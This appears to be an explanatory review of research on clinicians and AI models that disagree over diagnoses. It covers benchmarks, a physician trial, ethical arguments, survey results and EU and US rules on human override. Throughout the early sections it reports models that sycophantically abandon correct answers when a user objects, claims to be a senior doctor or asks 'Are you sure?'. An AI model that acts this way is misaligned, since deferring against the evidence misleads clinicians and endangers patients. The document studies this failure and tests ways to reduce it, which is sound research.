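GPT-4o almost always switched to the clinician's answer and Qwen3 with reasoning almost never did, yet both ended up correct about half the time, no better than settling each disagreement with a coin toss. GPT-5 did best without reasoning, but this depends on how often the clinician is right. If the clinician is right in only 20% of disagreements, GPT-5 ends up correct 61% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it. If the clinician is right in 80% of them, the figures are 80% and 40%. The two settings do equally well when the clinician is right in about 40%. So a model that rarely changes its answer may suit a novice who is often wrong, and one that changes it more readily may suit a specialist who is often right. These are rough estimates, since each setting got different cases wrong to begin with.

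A clinician can use the same numbers to judge how much weight to give the model's agreement. If she is right in half of their disagreements, the probability that she is right rises only to 51% when GPT-4o concedes, but to about 82% when GPT-5 with reasoning does. When GPT-5 with reasoning does not concede, she is still right about 44% of the time, so its refusal is only weak evidence that she is wrong.

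Most models accepted implausible diagnoses less often than plausible ones, but GPT-4o still accepted 79% of those that an expert would not have listed at all. Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 17% when she merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement.

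### Do newer models hold firm?

Later tests cover some of the same companies' newer models. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one false claim supporting a wrong answer, such as an invented exception to a guideline. On average, the models then got 51.5% of these questions wrong.

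When Zhou and colleagues instead added a claim for every option, including a true one for the correct answer, the figure fell to 18.7%. A clinician who argues only for her own diagnosis is closer to the first situation, and she may get a better answer if she also gives the model the evidence for the alternatives. The test is a little too harsh on the models, because a panel that reviewed a sample of the questions judged the original answer still correct in only 84% of them. In the others, changing the answer may have been reasonable.

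A model's answer also depends on who seems to be speaking. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then gave each model the same wrong diagnosis, attributed to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model's final accuracy was lower with clinicians than with neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Most of the models were small or open, and the strongest was GPT-5-mini. In a separate check on GPT-5-mini, the researchers changed only the description of the source, and the model's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours.

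A doctor who wants a second opinion gains little from a model that defers to her because of her title, and the clinicians in this test offered no new findings. Trusting experienced clinicians more than neighbours is still sensible, and a test in which the advice is always wrong makes any trust look like a fault.

No company's models are consistently the most likely to keep their answers when challenged. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times in a row, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism. On diagnostic cases, the Gemini models kept between 81% and 94% of their original answers, GPT-5 kept 83%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 5%. Gemini 3 Pro was also among the models least affected by misleading input in simulations by Lopez and colleagues. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, a false claim overturned 65%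 of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning and 36% of those from GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning.

How often a model keeps its answer also depends on the task. GPT-5 kept most of its diagnoses but only 17% of its answers to questions about medical research, where it had to choose between yes, no and maybe. On those questions it abandoned 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its wrong ones, and most of the other models showed a similar pattern. This may be partly because the models tended to settle on "maybe", which is often wrong but hard to argue against. Because results vary so much, a hospital would have to test a model on the kinds of cases the hospital sees, with objections like those its clinicians make.

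### "Are you sure?"

Even a mild challenge that adds no information, such as asking a model whether it is sure, can make its answer worse. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports an evaluation of ten models by Samsel and colleagues (2026), in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy overall because more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The effect also appears outside medicine. *MedPRESS* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which similar simple challenges made models change 46% of their answers and reduced accuracy by 17%.

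Asking a model to reconsider can lower its accuracy even if it changes a larger share of its wrong answers than its right ones, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. When asked to reconsider, it changes 10% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and half of the changed wrong answers become right. It loses eight correct diagnoses and gains three, so it finishes with 75.

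Models give up correct answers much more often when the user questioning them also claims authority. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models over three rounds of pressure. GPT-4o gave up 16% of its correct answers when the user repeatedly asked it to verify them, and 96% when the user posed as a senior doctor who disagreed. Across all the kinds of pressure, GPT-4o kept 42% of its correct answers, while the two steadiest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, each kept at least 86%.

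A clinician does better to ask a question whose answer she can check. If she asks which finding most favours a clot over pneumonia, and the model cites a low oxygen level, she can look up the patient's level and judge whether it distinguishes the two diagnoses.

### Reducing the clinician's influence

Lopez and colleagues tested three ways to make models less dependent on a clinician's mistakes. The easiest was to express uncertainty by putting a passage containing the words "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input. They also tried telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced. Without these prompts, misleading input lowered the scores of GPT-5 (no reasoning) by 10.4 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 2.9 points. Stating uncertainty reversed the loss in all three models and preserved the benefit of expert input.

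With the prompts, the average share of moderately harmful suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of its runs also fell from 24% to 1%. But GPT-5 and Gemini ranked the correct diagnosis first about as rarely as before. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once without the prompts, and between 37% and 52% with them.

A doctor who is confidently wrong won't think to tell the model that she is unsure. Software could add that statement to every message, since it did no harm when the clinician was right. Lopez and colleagues tested it only where a clinician shares her view at the start, so it may not help once she begins to argue.

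Another remedy is to run the model repeatedly and keep only the suggestions that appear in more than half of the runs. The table gives the average share of harmful next steps that models repeated.

| Possible harm | In at least one of 20 runs | In more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a suggestion that appears in one run out of 20 counts fully in the middle column, but a clinician who runs the model once has only a 5% chance of seeing it. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful next steps, and GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal ones. Repeated runs can't filter out mistakes that a model makes consistently, just as agents built on the same model can share a blind spot.

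With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points to misleading input instead of 10.4, and Qwen3 lost 3.9 instead of 11.7. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. It also reduced GPT-5's corrigibility from 86% to 26%.

Training a model to stand firm can also leave it resistant to valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of correct answers maintained under pressure. It then kept over 99% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with under 2% before. But when they gave it valid evidence against its wrong answers, it corrected only 60% of them. With a different training method, the model corrected 98% of its wrong answers when given valid evidence, but kept only 11% of its correct answers under pressure.

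### The Tool to Teammate trial

The trial by Everett and colleagues looked at what real clinicians do with an AI's answer, which simulations can't show. It gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion.

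The researchers randomly assigned sessions to two arms. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and had the chance to revise their answers. Graders who did not know the source of an answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

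| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arms did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The 75% for conventional resources is the AI-second physicians' own score before they saw the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Neither arm differed significantly from AI alone, which scored 90% according to the abstract (the median was 89.5%).

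The order made no significant difference to the overall score. The AI-first arm scored 3 points higher (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first arm scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. This favours putting the AI first when it is better than the physician, as it was here. If the AI were weaker, its influence could lower the physician's score.

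Even with a good AI, the exchange sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the AI-second arm, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after physicians saw the AI's response and rose in 52. The trial also provides little evidence about arguing itself, since a third of the physicians in that arm wrote nothing beyond the required input, yet everyone in that third changed an answer.

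### Who should go first?

Whoever answers second may lean towards the first answer. A clinician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may look for findings that fit it. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened in the AI-first arm, though they did not measure it directly. In the AI-second arm, the AI's diagnoses leaned towards the physicians', even though the system was instructed to produce them independently. Across 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases.

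Lopez and colleagues found the same effect when they gave GPT-4o physicians' answers from the trial. The share of its lists that contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%. Stating a view in the opening message may be especially risky. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites a 2025 study, SycEval, in which models were more likely to accept a false medical claim in the first question than in a later challenge.

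These findings lead to conflicting advice. For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before entering any human reasoning. The *Nature Medicine* study of skin disease recommended that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, although final accuracy there was about the same in either order. But a clinician can follow both recommendations if neither she nor the AI sees the other's answer until both have finished:

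1. The clinician gives the AI the patient's history, examination findings and test results, but not her diagnosis or plan.
2. She records her leading diagnosis, the main alternatives and her next step while the AI's answer stays hidden.
3. The software shows both answers and marks where they differ.
4. For each difference that would change treatment, both sides give the findings behind their view. The clinician checks these against the record or the patient.
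5. If a fact was missing or wrong, she corrects it and runs the case again in a new conversation, still without her opinion.
6. She decides, and records what changed her mind or why nothing did.

The fifth step helps show whether the AI corrected its answer or deferred to the clinician. Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia, but the clinician suspects a clot. She tells it so, adds that one of the patient's legs is swollen, and it changes its answer to a clot. She then starts a new conversation and mentions the swollen leg but not her suspicion. If the answer is still a clot, the finding probably changed the diagnosis. If the answer is pneumonia again, her opinion may have changed the earlier one. One new run can differ by chance, so several would be better.

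The Tool to Teammate trial comes closest to testing this procedure, but neither of its arms kept both judgements independent. In the AI-first arm, the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and in the AI-second arm, the AI saw the physicians' answers first. Some AI-second physicians mistakenly pasted in only the case, which would have kept the AI's answer independent, but there were at most six of them. The simulations support withholding the clinician's view from the AI at first, but they can't show whether the later exchange would improve her decisions.

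The procedure would also take time. The physicians in the trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, which is realistic for a puzzling admission but not for a routine prescription. The patient's record will often contain a colleague's working diagnosis, so if the AI reads the record, hiding the clinician's own view may not be enough to keep the AI's answer independent.

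## Whose judgement should prevail when the disagreement remains?

A clinician may check the facts, consider the AI's reasons and still disagree with it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe an invented case in which a 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, so anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing, are riskier than usual.

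An AI has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as the clinicians. It recommends a full dose, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't settle the matter because the evidence on small clots is mixed. Pozzi and colleagues find three general answers in the literature: Dr Parker should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another physician.

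### Deferring to the AI

A doctor who sticks to her own view against a more accurate AI is choosing the answer that is more likely to be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues attribute the clearest version of this argument to Bjerring and Busch, who hold that doctors must adopt a superior AI's verdict because they have a duty to believe what the evidence supports. But Bjerring and Busch also think that doing so would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. Their argument is about what a doctor should believe, and they don't offer it as a rule for treating patients.

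Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. They suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", since several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating it. But they conclude that clinicians face a dilemma, because deferring also blurs accountability and exposes patients to risks that nobody can easily assess. Pozzi and colleagues therefore overstate their position by counting them as defenders of deference. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions may also have learned the mistakes those experts share.

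The main objection to deference is that the doctor and the AI often have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard about the patient's bad experiences with anticoagulants. The AI's past accuracy doesn't show how it would perform with that information. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims of AI superiority are often inflated. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because the AI alone outscored physicians with conventional resources in the Tool to Teammate trial. However, the trial used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to record.

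### Letting the clinician overrule

Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association gives clinicians the power to override AI. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and remain responsible for the consequences. The argument for this is that the clinician can examine and talk to the patient, and later explain the decision.

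The weakness of this position is that it lets clinicians overrule the AI without establishing when they should. Pozzi and colleagues point to a guideline under which humans overrule the AI "when necessary". A doctor who dislikes algorithms could routinely reject good advice and still comply. As an example of the danger, they cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, in which a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that similar cases in medicine are poorly documented. The many inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts described earlier are more direct evidence.

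### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a physician must get a second opinion from another physician only when the AI's diagnosis contradicts her own. The rule saves the second physician's time in most cases and gives the first a human colleague to consult in the rest.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two physicians can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, and can share responsibility for the result. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who sends a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before she can discuss it. They think the first physician should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody is left to answer for it, but could still treat it as a good reason to ask someone else.

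The rule suits a slow diagnosis better than an emergency. Pozzi et al. point out that waiting for a colleague could delay treatment of the clot, and that the colleague might recommend something different again, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, also note that physicians might look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. Software could prevent this by showing the AI's answer only after the physician has recorded a diagnosis.

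Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justification too. If a physician and an AI make the same mistake, the rule would leave it unchecked. Pozzi and colleagues cite another group's term for this, "false confirmation", and warn that it can make a physician more confident in a wrong decision.

### Keeping the disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues think all three answers rely too much on authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's belief gives other people a reason to disregard their own evidence. Neither Dr Parker nor the AI deserves that kind of deference, since each may have information the other lacks.

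They would have her find out why her judgement differs from the AI's advice. The two may be based on different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or give priority to different outcomes. She could then repeat a test, gather more evidence, change a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. In the example, she might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly treats disagreement as a reason to check the inputs and evidence, and recommends another method or a second opinion when the stakes justify it.

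This is good advice while there is time to act on it. Eventually Dr Parker must either give the drug or withhold it, and the decision is still hers. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for disagreements, so she has much the same discretion that they criticise in the guidelines on overruling. A compromise can also be worse than either original plan, because a short course could cause a bleed and still fail to prevent another clot.

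### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a clot. The AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- Only the AI is right: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Only the clinician is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

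The AI is therefore right in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% of their disagreements.

Now suppose the clinician has examined the patient, and what she learns makes her right 95% of the time in this kind of case. The two products become 0.045 and 0.095, and the AI is right in only 32% of disagreements, although it is as accurate as before. Under these assumptions, whichever of the two is more accurate for patients like this one is always more likely to be right when they disagree.

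The same assumptions allow a comparison of the three policies. The table gives the share of all cases that each would get right.

| Policy | Clinician is right 80% of the time | Clinician is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Always follow the clinician | 80% | 95% |
| An equally accurate second physician settles disagreements | 93% | 99% |

Having a second physician decide disputed cases gives the best results, and she would have to see only 26% of cases in the first column and 14% in the second. But those results depend on the assumption that she is as accurate in disputed cases as in others. Disputed cases are probably harder, and doctors with similar training may make similar mistakes. In the first column, she would have to be right in more than 69% of disputed cases to do better than the AI.

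The AI and the clinician can also make the same errors, for example when a clot is barely visible. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%. Then only the AI is right in 12% of cases and only the clinician in 2%, so the AI is right in 86% of disagreements. Agreement is also less reassuring, because their shared answers are right 91% of the time, compared with 97% when their errors are independent. Jongsma and Sand's objection therefore matters most where the AI and the clinician tend to miss the same things.

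Average accuracy may not reflect accuracy for a particular patient. If the AI is right for only 70% of patients with kidney disease, and the clinician for 80%, the AI is right in 37% of their disagreements, down from 69%. The prevalence of the condition also matters. If only one patient in ten has a clot, and the original accuracies of 90% and 80% hold for patients with and without one, the chance of a clot is only 20% when the AI reports one and the clinician doesn't. When the clinician reports a clot and the AI doesn't, the AI is right 95% of the time. The 69% figure is an average across both kinds of disagreement.

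When there are more than two options, the AI and the clinician may disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a hard case has five possible diagnoses, the AI is right 60% of the time and the clinician 50%, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. When they disagree, the AI is right 46% of the time, the clinician 31%, and neither 23%. If another test could help, choosing between their answers would be a poor way to settle such a case.

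The more likely diagnosis isn't always the one to act on. If treating a patient who has no clot does three times as much harm as leaving a clot untreated, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of a clot is above 75%. A doctor who accepts a 69% chance should therefore still withhold the drug.

Another method combines the two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes adding the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling them to total 100%. If the clinician gives pneumonia an 80% chance and a clot 20%, while the AI gives them 40% and 60%, the combined figures are 60% and 40%. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but it gives both opinions equal weight, even if one doesn't account for a crucial fact.

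None of these calculations settles Dr Parker's case. She and the AI agree that there is a clot but disagree about treatment. Nobody knows the right answer to that question, so "90% accurate" has no clear meaning there.

### Does a clinician need an explanation?

Kempt and Nagel argue that a clinician can't responsibly settle a disagreement in the AI's favour without reasons. If she follows the AI because it is usually right, and the patient is harmed, she can't explain why she thought it was right about this patient. They don't think feature attributions solve the problem, because the clinician has to use her own assumptions to turn the scores into reasons.

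They were writing in 2021 about systems that could not respond to an argument. Language models can, but some change their answers as readily under pressure as in response to evidence, so their agreement is a weak substitute for a colleague's.

The usual reply is that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, recounts Alex London's examples of aspirin, which doctors used for many years with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and lithium, whose mechanism is still poorly understood. Doctors prescribed both drugs because they worked. If careful testing can justify prescribing lithium, it can also justify following an AI whose reasoning is hidden.

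Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. One objection to comparing AI with drugs is that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not. An AI for diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Another is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her own reasons for choosing it and can notice, for example, that the trials included hardly anyone of her patient's age.

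Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor can check an AI by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. This requires developers to publish what data they used, but not to explain each output. An explanation wouldn't guarantee that the model works in a new hospital. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, likewise argue that belief in an AI's output is justified by the AI's reliability. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* found that obstetricians and midwives also wanted AI to be reliable, and expected to keep the authority to decide themselves.

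A reliable test can justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer, even if nobody can explain the result. Whether the doctor should give chemotherapy, though, also depends on the patient's health and wishes. Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, but argues that a physician who advises a patient must be able to give reasons that the patient can question.

Dr Parker could give such reasons without knowing how the AI works, by describing the clot, the risk of bleeding and the evidence for each treatment. To judge the disagreement, she most needs to know whether the AI had the facts she is relying on and how well it has performed for similar patients. If it never received the history of bleeding, she has good reason to discount its advice, but if it did, she should be less sure that her objection adds new information. A list of inputs and a good validation study would help her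 more than most feature attributions.

### What the patient's values decide

A patient's values can determine whether treating a clot is worthwhile, but not whether there is one. Suppose, using invented figures, that full treatment would lead to two further clots and five major bleeds among 100 such patients, while monitoring would lead to four further clots and two major bleeds.

A patient who fears clots and bleeds equally should prefer monitoring, which leads to six bad events instead of seven. If the patient considers a clot twice as bad as a bleed, the weighted harm is 9 with treatment and 10 with monitoring, so treatment is slightly better. The two options are equal when a clot is one and a half times as bad as a bleed. Dr Parker and the AI could agree on every probability and still recommend different options, because they made different assumptions about what the patient wants to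 avoid. Pozzi and colleagues note that both recommendations can count as cautious, since one guards against another clot and the other against bleeding.

An AI may have a preference about outcomes built in. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, although some patients would rather have less pain. A doctor can make the same mistake by assuming that every patient shares her fear of bleeding.

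How far the patient's values can settle the disagreement depends on why the case is borderline. When no option is known to be best, the choice may reasonably rest on those values. When the model's estimate is near its threshold, they can be a reason to move the threshold. If the clinician can't tell whether a shadow is a clot, she needs better evidence, and the patient's preferences matter mainly for deciding how much more testing to do.

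*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns against asking patients to decide whether the doctor or the AI is more believable, since they usually can't assess either. Dr Parker can instead explain what each treatment might do and ask which outcome the patient most wants to avoid. Pozzi and colleagues think she should also be open about the disagreement and monitor the patient.

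### What patients, students and physicians prefer

In most surveys, people favour the doctor's judgement over the AI's. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, surveyed 229 patients awaiting scans in Cologne between February and May 2020. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 844 students in Munich in October 2019, during their first days at medical school. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* (2024) surveyed about 160 physicians on the same question and included asking for a third opinion as a possible answer.

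| Who answered, and about what | Follow the physician | Follow the AI | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, on diagnosis | 66.8% | 2.6% | 24.5% undecided |
| New medical students, on treatment | 82.5% | 8.4% | 30.5% let the patient choose |
| Physicians, if the AI is equally accurate | 44% | 1% | 53% ask for a third opinion |
| Physicians, if the AI is more accurate | 18% | 11% | 68% ask for a third opinion |

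The students' figures add up to more than 100% because they rated each option separately. The abstract of the patient survey reports 96.2% support for the physician, but this excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer. The patients also didn't know how accurate the AI was, so their answers don't show what they would want if it were clearly better. They already rated AI above physicians for planning treatment according to the latest science. The students were told that the algorithm was "well-tested and accurate", and most still preferred the physician, though they had barely begun their training.

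Among the physicians, support for the physician fell by more than half when the AI was more accurate than they were, but most of those who changed their minds wanted a third opinion rather than the AI's answer. Seeking a third opinion is close to the rule Kempt and Nagel propose. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, found that most patients wanted physicians to use AI as a tool, while some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

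Both German surveys also took place before most people had used a chatbot. In the more recent *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of 12,652 patients favoured hospitals and clinics that use AI to help with diagnosis. But patients can want a doctor to use AI and still want her to have the final say. In focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), all but three participants would have chosen a radiology practice that used AI if they might have a serious neurological disease, provided physicians remained responsible for the diagnosis.

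In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021 about an algorithm that rules out heart disease. Ten of the cardiologists and 11 of the patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. One cardiologist would always overrule the system on a gut feeling that something was wrong. Another thought that if strict rules dictated what to do at each score, the cardiologist would be in a "straitjacket" and should no longer have to answer for the result.

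## Do law, liability and workload leave clinicians free to disagree?

To overrule an AI, a doctor needs software that lets doctors reject its output, an employer that allows them to do so, time to work out an objection, and some confidence that the objection won't end in a lawsuit. The Dutch cardiologist who would always overrule the AI on a gut feeling assumed that nothing would prevent this. Of these conditions, European and American law deal mainly with the software.

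### The European duty to allow an override

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Broadly, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The person overseeing it must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
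- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output, in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal
- stop the system safely.

*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the system itself must make it possible for someone to check the output, and that the developer must either build in the means or work out what the hospital needs to do. A hospital therefore can't meet the oversight duty by writing a checking procedure. Article 26(2) separately requires the hospital to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The Act also requires "the necessary support" for them, which could include time, but it doesn't specify how much.

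For medical devices, none of this binds developers or hospitals yet. The Act's last rules were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU postponed some of the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* confirms that medical devices fall under the later date.

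The industry had wanted more than a delay, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. But the amended Act lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the oversight rules for medical devices may still change. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

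Article 14 gives a clinician the means to override AI advice, but it doesn't specify when she should or protect her if she turns out to be wrong.

### The American test of independent review

Under a 2016 American statute, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The fourth criterion, which Hooper Lundy quotes, is that the software's purpose includes letting a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

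In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies the criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

Software previously had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules. The FDA will no longer enforce those rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other exemption criteria. Clinicians may therefore lose the ranked alternatives that would have shown them how close a decision was.

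The FDA also moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion, which covers the kind of advice the software gives, to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician who has to act at once may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the practical result is much the same as before, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A tool that suggests antidepressants could qualify for the exemption, while one that advises on a patient in septic shock probably could not. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however clear its explanations are, because it fails a different criterion.

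Frier Levitt says that to pass the fourth criterion, a developer should state the software's intended use, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. This would tell Dr Parker whether the AI was meant to take a history of bleeding into account. But the test concerns what the software is for, and a company doesn't have to show that clinicians review anything. The antibiotic prescribers described earlier rarely opened the explanations. If clinicians treat exempt software the same way, neither the regulator nor the user will have examined much of its advice.

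### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused harm. AI advice can help the patient's lawyer argue this, by letting him ask why the doctor followed bad advice without checking it or why she ignored a warning that was right.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) measured part of this effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine judging a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

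| The AI's part | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Missing something the AI had found raised the share by 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Radiologists got no significant protection when the AI had made the same mistake. A radiologist who doubts an AI's warning therefore has a legal reason to order another scan anyway. The experiment did not include a radiologist who acted on a false alarm, so it didn't measure how much blame that would bring.

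In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people blamed the physician less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. Physicians were safest when they gave standard care that the AI had also recommended. This doesn't help Dr Parker, because the guidelines don't settle her case.

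Participants in both experiments read short written accounts. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts. They are better evidence that disagreeing with an AI can change how people judge the same mistake.

### Where the lawsuits have been

*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) analysed 12 legal cases and 19 reported harms from American health care between 2021 and 2024. None involved a malpractice claim over a decision a physician had made with AI.

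Eleven of the 12 legal cases concerned clinical decision-making, and in all 11 someone other than a physician was using the AI. Several states had used algorithms to cut or reallocate benefits for disabled people. Health insurers had used predictions of recovery time to stop paying for elderly patients' care, even when physicians had documented that the patients needed longer. In these cases the AI's output was used to override clinicians' judgment, and clinicians could not have objected through their own software.

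How quickly an algorithm was stopped also depended on whether a state or a private company used it. Judges often ordered states to stop fairly soon, because the algorithms violated vulnerable people's rights. Private companies' algorithms ran for longer, often until patients brought class actions.

Mansi and Riedl suggest three reasons for the lack of malpractice cases. First, most physicians were not yet using AI for clinical decisions; in a survey of more than 1,200 primary care physicians, 23% were. Second, patients may not know that an AI was involved. Third, when a tool performed badly, physicians complained and hospitals withdrew it before anyone sued.

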